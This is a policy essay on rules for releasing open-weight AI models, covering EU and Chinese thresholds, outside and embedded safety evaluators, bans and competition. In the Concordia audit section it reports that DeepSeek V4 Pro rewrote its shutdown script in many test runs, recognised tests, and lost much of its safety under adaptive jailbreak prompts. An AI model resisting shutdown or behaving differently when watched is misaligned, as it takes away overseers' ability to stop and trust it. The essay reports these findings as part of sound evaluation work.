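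Training a model with more than 10^25 operations triggers an assessment but doesn't forbid the provider to publish it. Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025 with contributions from companies and others, developers define their own levels of risk in terms of capability, add safety margins and justify the risk they accept. European lawmakers chose which models to scrutinize, but they left developers to propose the point at which a model is too dangerous, and the Commission reviews those proposals.

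The Commission has been able to enforce that review since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's main proposal to amend the Act, the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, was mostly about delaying the rules for high-risk uses and would leave the open-source relief and the compute presumption unchanged.

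### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, including technologies for large models, agents and computing clusters (商务部, 2026).

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the annex item by item. The technology of a large model would be restricted, so that exporting it requires a licence, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

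- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Ranking is therefore a separate criterion. *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) reported that the draft left the performance level to be defined in the final version, but Token Runner quotes a definition from the annex, and 玉渊谭天 gives the same criteria.

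These conditions can cover quite different models. For example, a model with two trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 operations to train, by the formula above. That is less than a tenth of China's compute limit and just under Europe's, but the model would still need a Chinese export licence because of its size.

The ministries name no models, but *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) lists Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as having more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but would meet the ranking condition.

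The ranking works like a reference threshold. The top ten always contains ten models, however safe or dangerous they are. A model that ranks eighth in March and fourteenth in June would no longer meet this condition, so a company could escape it by waiting. Public evaluations mostly measure general ability, so the ranking would miss a specialised biology model.

Other limits in the draft depend on training data or use. Models trained on what China classes as "core data" and offered as a service would be prohibited exports whatever their size, and those trained on "important data" would be restricted. The draft would also ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. The malicious-code item comes closest to a limit on a dangerous capability. Its reach would depend on whether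 officials applied it to general-purpose models that write good malware or only to tools built for that purpose.

#### What the controls would leave open

The commerce ministry explained the scope of the export restrictions in answers to journalists, which Xinhua published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through an API, an app or a website, and companies could offer small versions that run on a customer's device. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

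The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. A new open-source release would not be exempt but would qualify for automatic licensing, which the ministry says allows export more or less as soon as the company files. So a developer about to publish a top-ten model would have to tell the government first, but could expect a licence.

The controls would most affect private transfers, such as selling a model's intellectual property to a foreign company. The case of Manus, an AI agent developed in China, helps explain why. As 荣 recounts, the company moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Chinese authorities prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was over. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes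 a trade scholar who describes the catalogue as protecting the country's economic and technological interests. The ministry also gives safety reasons, especially the danger that malicious groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Both motives are plausible, but a rule that subjects a private sale to more scrutiny than a worldwide download is better suited to keeping ownership in China than to preventing misuse.

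Work on the draft began in the first half of 2026. Lawyers who took part told 玉渊谭天 that the ministries had revised the technical criteria as the industry developed and had taken up many of the concerns companies had raised. This probably made the criteria more practical, but it also means that the businesses subject to the threshold helped set it.

#### Status

The consultation closed on 15 November 2026. Token Runner had found no final catalogue as of 28 October, and the criteria above are those of the draft. Since the day of the announcement, companies have had to register before they export a listed technology, and they must do so until the revised catalogue takes effect. Exporters are responsible for judging whether their technology is covered, according to the full set of answers in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Registration is not a licence, and it has not stopped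 open releases. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then published models and licensed them abroad, according to 玉渊谭天.

### Which of these are thresholds for release

| Rule | What triggers it | Effect on publishing weights | Is it a release threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, 2024 | No level set | None; the government monitors | No |
| US export rule, 2025 (withdrawn) | A closed model above 10^26 operations and stronger than the best open one | None; published weights were exempt | No |
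| EU AI Act | 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | The provider must assess and reduce systemic risk, and the Commission can restrict the model | Partly |
| US voluntary review, 2026 | Not public | Apparently none | No |
| China's draft controls | 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking | The developer needs a licence, which is automatic for open-source release | In form only |

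None of these rules allows weights to be released by default below a stated level of dangerous capability and forbids release above it. The EU's rules come closest, because they lighten the duties on weaker open-source models and can stop a provider from offering a dangerous model. But the EU's numerical threshold only selects models for scrutiny, and the decision about each one comes later. The two American measures that imposed any control targeted closed models, which is nearly the reverse of conditional openness.

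Officials could turn China's draft into a release threshold just by replacing automatic licensing for open-source releases with case-by-case decisions, leaving the criteria as they are. They have considered something similar. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possible limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models.

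Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that Beijing could stop open-weight releases by legal or other means, and infers from the continuing releases that it did not yet consider the risk unacceptable. Open models bring Chinese companies users, investment and talent, and they undercut expensive American services. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using the models would lead the government to restrict them, since it already watches the domestic internet closely and the best models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change its mind.

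## Who checks compliance, and what happens when a model fails

A limit on publishing weights only works if someone tests the model, someone checks that the developer drew a reasonable conclusion from the tests, and someone can stop the release if the model fails. These jobs need different kinds of access and independence, so one organisation is unlikely to be suited to all of them.

A tester needs technical skill, access to the model and the freedom to report bad results. The developer can pay for the work, provided the fee does not depend on the findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

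Checking the developer's decision requires documents more than computing power. Suppose a model scores 65 and the developer's rule allows release up to 66. A checker would want to know how the developer chose its safety margin, whether it left out an unfavourable test and who approved the release, and running the model can't reveal any of this. The checker should also have nothing to gain from either outcome, which rules out the developer's own staff, rivals that sell hosted access and companies that sell chips for running open models. DeepSeek doesn't meet this condition because its checker is an internal committee.

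Only a government has the legal power to enforce the threshold, because an evaluator cannot stop a company from publishing a model's weights. If the government refuses to allow a release, the developer should be able to appeal.

### How many developers do the testing

Most developers of open-weight models don't test them adequately. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluation practices designed mainly for closed models miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four criteria for "proportional evaluation" and apply them to 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

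Outsiders had little evidence of where most of the other 36 families stood relative to any threshold. These families weren't necessarily dangerous. Many were probably well behind the frontier, and some developers may have run tests they never published.

### Concordia AI's audit of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned an outside evaluation of its flagship open-weight model, which is more than most developers do. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The evaluators compared the model with DeepSeek's April version, two open-weight rivals (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They also checked the logs for refusals, shortcuts and signs that the model had recognised a test, since any of these could distort a score.

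In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, and Concordia thought it might help people troubleshoot failed laboratory experiments. Under the release policy that DeepSeek posted about a week later, these results would probably put the model in L1, the tier with the fewest conditions, in every area, so this was a fairly easy case for the audit.

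Concordia ran its tests with and without guardrails, the extra filters that a provider can put around a model. The results without guardrails are the relevant ones for open release, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters. One test gave the model a task and a script that would shut it down afterwards. The model rewrote the script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. When attackers kept adapting their prompts to get past the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

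*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model showed signs of recognising the test in 80% of the unguarded runs, so the shutdown figure may be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

A more serious limitation is that Concordia worked through an API and did not alter the weights. It switched off the guardrails, but the model's trained refusals stayed in place. It also did not fine-tune the model to be better at hacking or biology, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. The audit is therefore good evidence about the model that people downloaded, but weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could turn it into.

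Concordia controlled publication. DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee beforehand. A fixed fee removes one reason to please the client, but an auditor may still hope for more work. Concordia also developed a risk framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, which makes one of the rival models in the comparison, and co-wrote the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines. Nothing suggests that the fee or these ties softened the report, which includes an embarrassing result about DeepSeek's main product. But if a law relied on such audits, it would be safer for a regulator to choose the auditor and collect the fee from the developer.

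The main problem was that Concordia published its report on 25 November, 104 days after the model's release on 13 August 2026 (Vals AI, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*). DeepSeek could use the findings to improve its own service or its next model, but it could not change the copies people already had. Tencent's timing was better. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release.

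### Evaluators inside the companies

Concordia had little more access to DeepSeek than a customer would. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by bringing evaluators into their offices. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what information falls within those categories.

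Anthropic compares METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners have legal authority from the government, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

METR's first report under the new arrangement examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, spent more than eleven weeks at the company and interviewed staff about fifteen times. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to list the important evidence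 it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-like access. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. Its four assessors are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. They can ask for more and will publicly report what OpenAI declines. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

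Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that it declined.

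| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's own risk assessment teams | Redacts information in predefined categories and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff | Can request redactions of confidential information and decides whether to confirm what employees said |
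| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected evaluations | Can request redactions of non-public information; bars results on internal-only models |
| Concordia AI for DeepSeek | API | None |

Concordia had the least access and the most freedom to publish, because an evaluator who sees no confidential information cannot reveal any. But this means the public is least likely to see evidence from the evaluators best placed to check a company's decision.

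Critics think OpenAI's restrictions go too far even allowing for this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Talking to employees helps evaluators find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

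#### Would this suit a developer that publishes weights?

Embedded evaluators would be useful to an open-weight developer, but for somewhat different reasons. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final model, shortly before release, is not enough, because some of the worst risks can arise while a company is still using the model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

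The final version of a model matters more when its weights are open, because people will download exactly that version and run it without the developer's monitoring. Anyone can test it after release without permission, but outsiders still can't see how the developer filtered the training data, which tests it ran but did not report, or why it decided that the model was safe to publish. An evaluator inside the developer could check all of these.

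The terms would have to change, however. OpenAI's assessors mostly study whether models work against their developers' intentions and whether the company would notice. For open weights, they would also need to study what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model. They would need enough time to finish before release, and a promise from the developer to wait for them. Redactions would protect fewer commercial secrets, since the company is about to publish its weights. But they would need to cover the details of how evaluators made the model better at hacking, because anyone who downloaded the model could follow the same steps.

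Staff time limits how widely embedded evaluation could be used. Apollo used six people for four months, or 24 person-months. The same effort for all 37 families in RAND's review would have taken 888 person-months, or about 56 people working full-time for the 16 months the review covers. Embedded evaluation is therefore practical only for models that simpler tests place near the threshold.

### Stopping a model that fails

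If a model fails before publication, the government can order one company to keep the weights on its servers. The order might still face a legal challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech under American law, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. These protections would probably include a deadline for the decision and a quick appeal to a court, so that officials could not block a model indefinitely by never deciding.

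After a model's weights are published, enforcement has to reach everyone who distributes or runs it. MacCarthy, who wants the American safety review to cover open-weight models, accepts that a review has little force unless the government can ban a model that fails. He thinks such a ban is feasible because most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would drive the model underground, where ordinary companies would not want to use it.

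The usual objection to a ban is that published weights are "shared globally in minutes", a phrase MacCarthy quotes from the reporter Tony Peng. On this view, a ban would stop law-abiding American companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would download a copy elsewhere. MacCarthy replies that people make the same argument against gun control, and that governments ban copyright infringement and child pornography even though some people break those laws.

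A ban doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. It would be most effective against the largest models, since few criminal groups own enough hardware to run them at full capacity and the rest would have to rent it. But a cloud company would first have to recognise the banned model on a customer's rented machines. It could compare files with a digital fingerprint of the original, but changing a single weight would change the fingerprint, and fine-tuning changes many weights. Smaller models are even harder to control because people can run them at home.

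MacCarthy's analogies also work better for some harms than for others. Each copyright-infringing copy a ban prevents reduces the damage a little, but one group with a copy of a dangerous model could be enough to start a pandemic. If 20 groups tried this and each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 64%. Keeping the model from half of them would lower that to 40%. The groups that still get a copy are likely to be the most determined and capable, so the improvement could be smaller.

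MacCarthy says the enforcement problem comes from companies, customers and computers outside American jurisdiction, and he wants cooperation with China to deal with it. He suggests requiring any model sold in the United States to comply with American safety rules, which would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) also favours mandatory safety testing for all models, including Chinese ones, over a ban based on where a model comes from.

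I think the best argument for a ban is that the threat of losing legitimate users could persuade a commercial developer to submit its next model for testing, even if the ban did little to remove the current one from circulation. Peng objects that a ban would mainly affect legitimate users, but those are the customers a commercial developer wants. The threat would not influence a developer with no interest in the American market.

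#### What export controls can reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

An episode he describes shows how much easier it is to control a hosted model than one whose weights people can download. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, including Americans, whom the licence requirement did not cover. It could do this because the models ran on machines it could control. It could not have disabled copies of the weights that people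 had already downloaded.

An export rule can stop a developer from sending unpublished weights abroad, and it can restrict hosted access or the supply of chips needed to run a large model. It can do much less about weights already on computers in many countries.

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The answers depend on which activity the government prohibits. A ban on uploading weights applies to developers and is fairly easy to enforce domestically. A ban on hosting or selling access to a model also involves platforms and cloud companies. A ban on possessing weights would require officials to search private computers, which would be intrusive and probably miss most copies.

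The sovereignty problem arises because the large American platforms have customers around the world. If the US government ordered them to remove a model, a hospital in Brazil that rents computers from Amazon could lose a tool that is legal in Brazil. Many countries value open weights because they reduce this dependence. A ban that several governments agreed on would be easier to defend than one that a single government imposed through its companies.

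### Why the audit has to come first

An audit can prevent much more damage if it happens before a model's weights are published. Suppose a dangerous model would do $50 billion of damage once published, and an audit has an 80% chance of detecting the danger. If the audit comes first and the developer obeys a refusal of permission to publish, the audit prevents $40 billion of expected damage for each dangerous model. If the audit comes after publication, and bans and warnings can prevent only a quarter of the damage, it prevents $10 billion.

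Waiting has drawbacks too, and whether it is justified depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. A developer could reasonably publish a model far below the threshold and let outsiders test the weights later, but should wait if the model is near the threshold. NTIA recommended a similar division in 2024, when it advised the US government to set criteria for which powerful models need testing before wide release of their weights, and to make the test results public where possible.

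An audit done after a model's weights are published can still warn defenders, correct the developer's account and improve the next release. CAISI, for example, estimated that DeepSeek's April version of V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, which helps in judging how quickly open models are catching up. But if an audit had found the published model to be above the risk threshold, the developer could not have followed the most important recommendation, to withhold the weights.

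## Whether competition advocates can accept closed frontier models

If an audit leads a developer to withhold a model's weights, people can still use the model as a hosted service, but they can't run it on their own machines, alter it as they like or buy it from a competing host. Competition advocates object to these limits for different reasons, and some of them would lose much more than others.

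Antitrust officials and campaigners want to limit the market power of large companies. If the best models stayed closed, the companies selling them would face one less outside check on their prices and terms. Khan (2024) made this case in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law. She told start-up founders that open weights could free them from the "arbitrary whims of closed developers", such as a sudden increase in API prices.

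A start-up that builds products on other companies' models would have to rent any model it needed above the threshold, possibly from a competitor. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) points out that the big AI companies are moving into applications, which gives them a reason to degrade or deny service to customers who have become rivals. The start-ups' investors would bear the same risk.

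Several large companies profit from open models without depending on them. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. Meta keeps its most advanced models closed but publishes some others. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* explains this publishing as a way to undercut closed competitors. These companies would lose some sales and bargaining power if the most capable models were closed, but they could easily afford hosted access.

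Governments outside the United States and China stand to lose the most independence if frontier models are closed. Few of them have companies that train models near the frontier, so they would rely on foreign companies and on the governments that regulate those companies.

### What the industry letter leaves open

In the open letter Microsoft published, dated 24 July 2026, the signatories oppose "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They name no threshold, but calling a restriction premature implies that a later one might be justified, and a narrow rule that several countries adopted together might not drive innovation overseas. They also write that the right response to the risks is not to "prohibit open weights". They clearly oppose a ban on all open-weight models, but it is less clear whether they would oppose withholding the weights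 of a few very capable ones.

The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", a phrase that the text allows to be read in two ways. If it means injuries that have already happened, a developer would not have to withhold a model until a similar one had done damage, so the protections would not prevent the release of the first dangerous model. If a dangerous capability shown in a pre-release test is enough, the demand is compatible with a fixed threshold.

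Their view of the frontier is also ambiguous. They expect most organisations to run cheap specialised models and use frontier-scale ones only for "genuine frontier problems", which suggests that most of the economy could do without open weights at the frontier. But they also want to keep "the frontier plural", and they warn that relying on a small number of closed models creates single points of failure. Five competing closed providers might keep the frontier plural but probably wouldn't remove that risk. They also say that defenders need "access to models with comparable capabilities". Hosted access could provide this, although it didn't for Hugging Face when closed models refused to help it study a break-in.

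The list of signatories doesn't establish what the letter means, because it includes companies with opposite business models. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, signed, and so did Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined days later, after their absence had drawn attention. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI told Axios that it saw open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that it had not spelled out. Its signature is therefore weak evidence that it opposes a threshold.

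Anthropic didn't sign the letter, but in its reply Amodei accepted that open weights give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted pre-release tests to settle such questions. A signatory who reads "demonstrated" to include test results could agree to such testing.

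### Who has accepted or refused a closed top tier

Among competition advocates, those who want European independence most clearly accept closed frontier models. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, told the European Commission that the safer a model is shown to be, the more openly developers should publish it. It proposed giving researchers access to frontier models above the safety threshold through restricted channels. It also expects closed models to remain better for many purposes and opposes forcing governments to buy open ones that are materially worse.

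Others accept a closed tier with conditions, or accept that some models will be closed but don't endorse a rule requiring it. The AI Frontiers commentary would allow restrictions on powerful open models only for unacceptable risks that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Brookings wants closed and open providers to "both thrive", and values closed providers because control over their products gives them a strong incentive to invest. In July 2026 nearly 200 American start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, urged the Trump administration not to ban Chinese open-weight models. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that they warned a ban would kill hundreds of start-ups and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of broad restrictions, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200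 US startups urge Trump administration*. A threshold that affected only a handful of models might count as targeted.

Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, comes closest to rejecting closed frontier models outright. His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* opposes a future in which the frontier is "accessible only inside a handful of private companies". *What counts as an AI startup*, by the policy team of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that governments should regulate harmful uses instead of setting thresholds, because "any kind of threshold is made to be gamed". It gives the example of a company that outsources training to keep its reported costs down. That is a good objection to thresholds based on cost or computation, but outsourcing wouldn't change how a finished model performs on a test of hacking ability.

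Several prominent advocates have taken no clear position. Khan praised open weights in 2024 but didn't say that the best models had to be open. She warned about misuse, restrictive licences and "open-first, closed-later" strategies, in which a company attracts developers with openness and closes its product once they depend on it. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, fears a system in which "only restrictive, closed AI can scale" and proposes investment in open models, but he does not address a safety rule for the most capable ones. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supports a statement calling for more American open models and more money to build them, although its title sounds like a rejection of closed ones. The Open Markets Institute and Public Knowledge, two American groups that campaign on competition, do not appear to have said whether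 they would accept closed frontier models.

The AI Now Institute, which studies power in the technology industry, doesn't appear to have said so either, but it has published an argument that makes the question less important. Whittaker (2026), the president of the messaging service Signal, argues in the AI Now interview *Reframing Impact* that open models are useful but do not challenge the concentration of data, computing power and distribution. A hospital that downloads a model still needs someone else's chips to run it, and a start-up still has to reach customers who already use the large platforms. If Whittaker is right, restricting the weights of the most capable models would reduce competition less than open-weight advocates claim. But she would not regard the result as competitive, since the leading companies would keep the advantages she considers most important.

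### Whether competition survives below the threshold

One argument that competition can survive closed frontier models is that much work doesn't need the best model. The American telecoms company AT&T uses open models for about 25% of its AI work and expects that share to reach 80%, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the open source AI debate*. Mozilla's July 2026 report puts the performance gap between open and closed models at 3%. It also found that changing the software around a model can affect performance more than changing the model, which gives a company without a frontier model another way to compete.

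Cheap open models can also hold down the price of closed ones. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* applies the economic theory of contestable markets, in which even a dominant company behaves competitively if its customers have a cheap and credible alternative. Suppose a business spends $1 million a month on a closed model and could move three quarters of the work to an open one at a tenth of the price. Its bill would fall to $325,000, so the closed provider has to cut its price for that work or risk losing it. But open models don't limit what the provider can charge for the remaining quarter, because they aren't good enough to replace the closed model there.

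How much customers save depends on which open model they choose. Alderson says that hosting companies generally charge less than a tenth of frontier prices for open models. But Tunguz, a venture investor, found in July 2026 that the median leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. The strongest open models are expensive to run because they are very large; Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. So the biggest savings come from smaller models, which a threshold would be least likely to affect.

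Models of a given ability have also become much cheaper to use. In *Mozilla Report*, Carey cites a price of $0.40 per million tokens for a model as good as GPT-4, down from $20 three years earlier. Mozilla attributes most of the drop to open-weight releases, although better chips and more efficient models must have contributed too.

Usage figures show that businesses take open models seriously, but they are easy to overstate. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* reports that Chinese open-weight models' share of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter passed 60% in July 2026, up from under 10% at the start of 2025. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to many models, so its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models.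 American Action Forum gives a similar figure, but only for developers who already build with open-source tools. If the estimate Cotton's office cites comes from this narrower figure, the share of all start-ups is considerably lower.

#### What the frontier is worth

Customers still pay far more for closed models. Mozilla estimates that open models handle roughly a third of real-world use but earn 4% of the revenue. Closed models therefore earn 96% of the revenue from two thirds of the use, or about 12 times as much per unit:

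(96 ÷ 66.7) ÷ (4 ÷ 33.3) ≈ 12

This difference is partly because a company that runs an open model on its own computers pays its developer nothing. But the difference also suggests that businesses use closed models for work where a better answer is worth a lot of money. In Mozilla's survey, 63% of developers had put closed models into real products, and 51% had done so with open ones. SlashData, which ran the survey, attributes this gap mainly to a lack of tools and support for open models, which a release threshold would not affect.

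The difference in ability is larger on long tasks. Carey reports that GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on command-line tasks, while the best open model scored 67.9%. If a job required success on five such tasks in a row, the closed model would finish about 40% of the time and the open one about 14%. This calculation overstates the difference because real users can correct errors along the way, but a modest advantage on one task can still determine which model a company trusts with a whole project.

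AI research may depend on the top tier more than any other work does. METR's evaluators estimated in October 2026 that AI was helping Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast as it could without AI. If a rival limited to weaker open models worked only 1.5 times as fast, then in one year Anthropic would do two years of work at the old pace and the rival would do 18 months, so the gap would grow by six months. The rival could rent Anthropic's public model to catch up, but not a model that Anthropic keeps for its own staff.

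In *Competition, Innovation, Research*, part of its 2024 report, NTIA warned that closed control of the most advanced models could entrench the largest companies. But it judged that open weights were unlikely to substantially affect the industry that builds those models, because of constraints such as access to computing power. For competition between frontier developers, access to chips therefore matters more than a release threshold.

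The level of the threshold matters a great deal to everyone who builds on the models. Foundation Capital reports that Kimi K3 came first on a public ranking for coding web interfaces, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the top four on broader evaluations, far ahead of every other open model. If a threshold had kept only that model closed, customers' open alternatives would have been well behind the frontier. Competition in routine work would probably have survived, but closed providers would have faced much less pressure on their most profitable work. The premise that enough competition survives is therefore fairly safe if the threshold affects only models more capable than today's best open ones, but doubtful if it is lower. The gap between open and closed models would also widen over time if a fixed threshold stopped open models from advancing.

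### Selective access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is one example of a closed top tier. Selected organisations have used Claude Mythos Preview through the programme for defensive work since April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic. Seven are large technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco). The others are the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, although Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits. With nine input tokens for every output token, the listed price averages $35 per million, nearly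 90 times the price of a model as good as GPT-4.

Eight of the 11 partners, counting Amazon for its cloud division, later signed the July letter defending open weights. They evidently could accept a closed frontier model, at least when they were allowed to use it.

Anthropic chose the participants. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after working with its existing partners, the security industry and the US government. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the criterion was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, which were largely missing from the first group. By 2 June the early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

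Madhavi Singh, writing in the University of Chicago's ProMarket, warned that Glasswing might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain competition. Singh argued that the partners' sharing of technical information and working practices could lead rivals to align their behaviour in the market. A court could also treat it as a group refusal to deal if the partners collectively keep outsiders from getting the model. Google could secure its browser before makers of competing browsers could secure theirs, and CrowdStrike could gain an advantage over smaller security firms. Singh also found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies counted as critical, since Meta and Oracle were not included.

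The information-sharing concern is the stronger of the two, because Anthropic confirms that partners exchange information and best practices. The refusal to deal is harder to establish because American law generally gives companies considerable freedom to choose their customers. The charge therefore depends on whether the partners helped decide whom to exclude. Anthropic's account suggests that it made the choice itself, although it consulted the partners about the expansion.

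Whether or not it is legal, the selection favoured organisations that were already important. Choosing organisations by how many people an attack would affect makes sense for security, but it almost guarantees that market leaders get access before their challengers. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced cyber tools, but only about 200, at most 0.1% of them, had been offered access by June. The head start was short because Anthropic released a model of the same kind to the public that month. A longer exclusive period would have raised a more serious competition problem.

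### Countries that depend on foreign models

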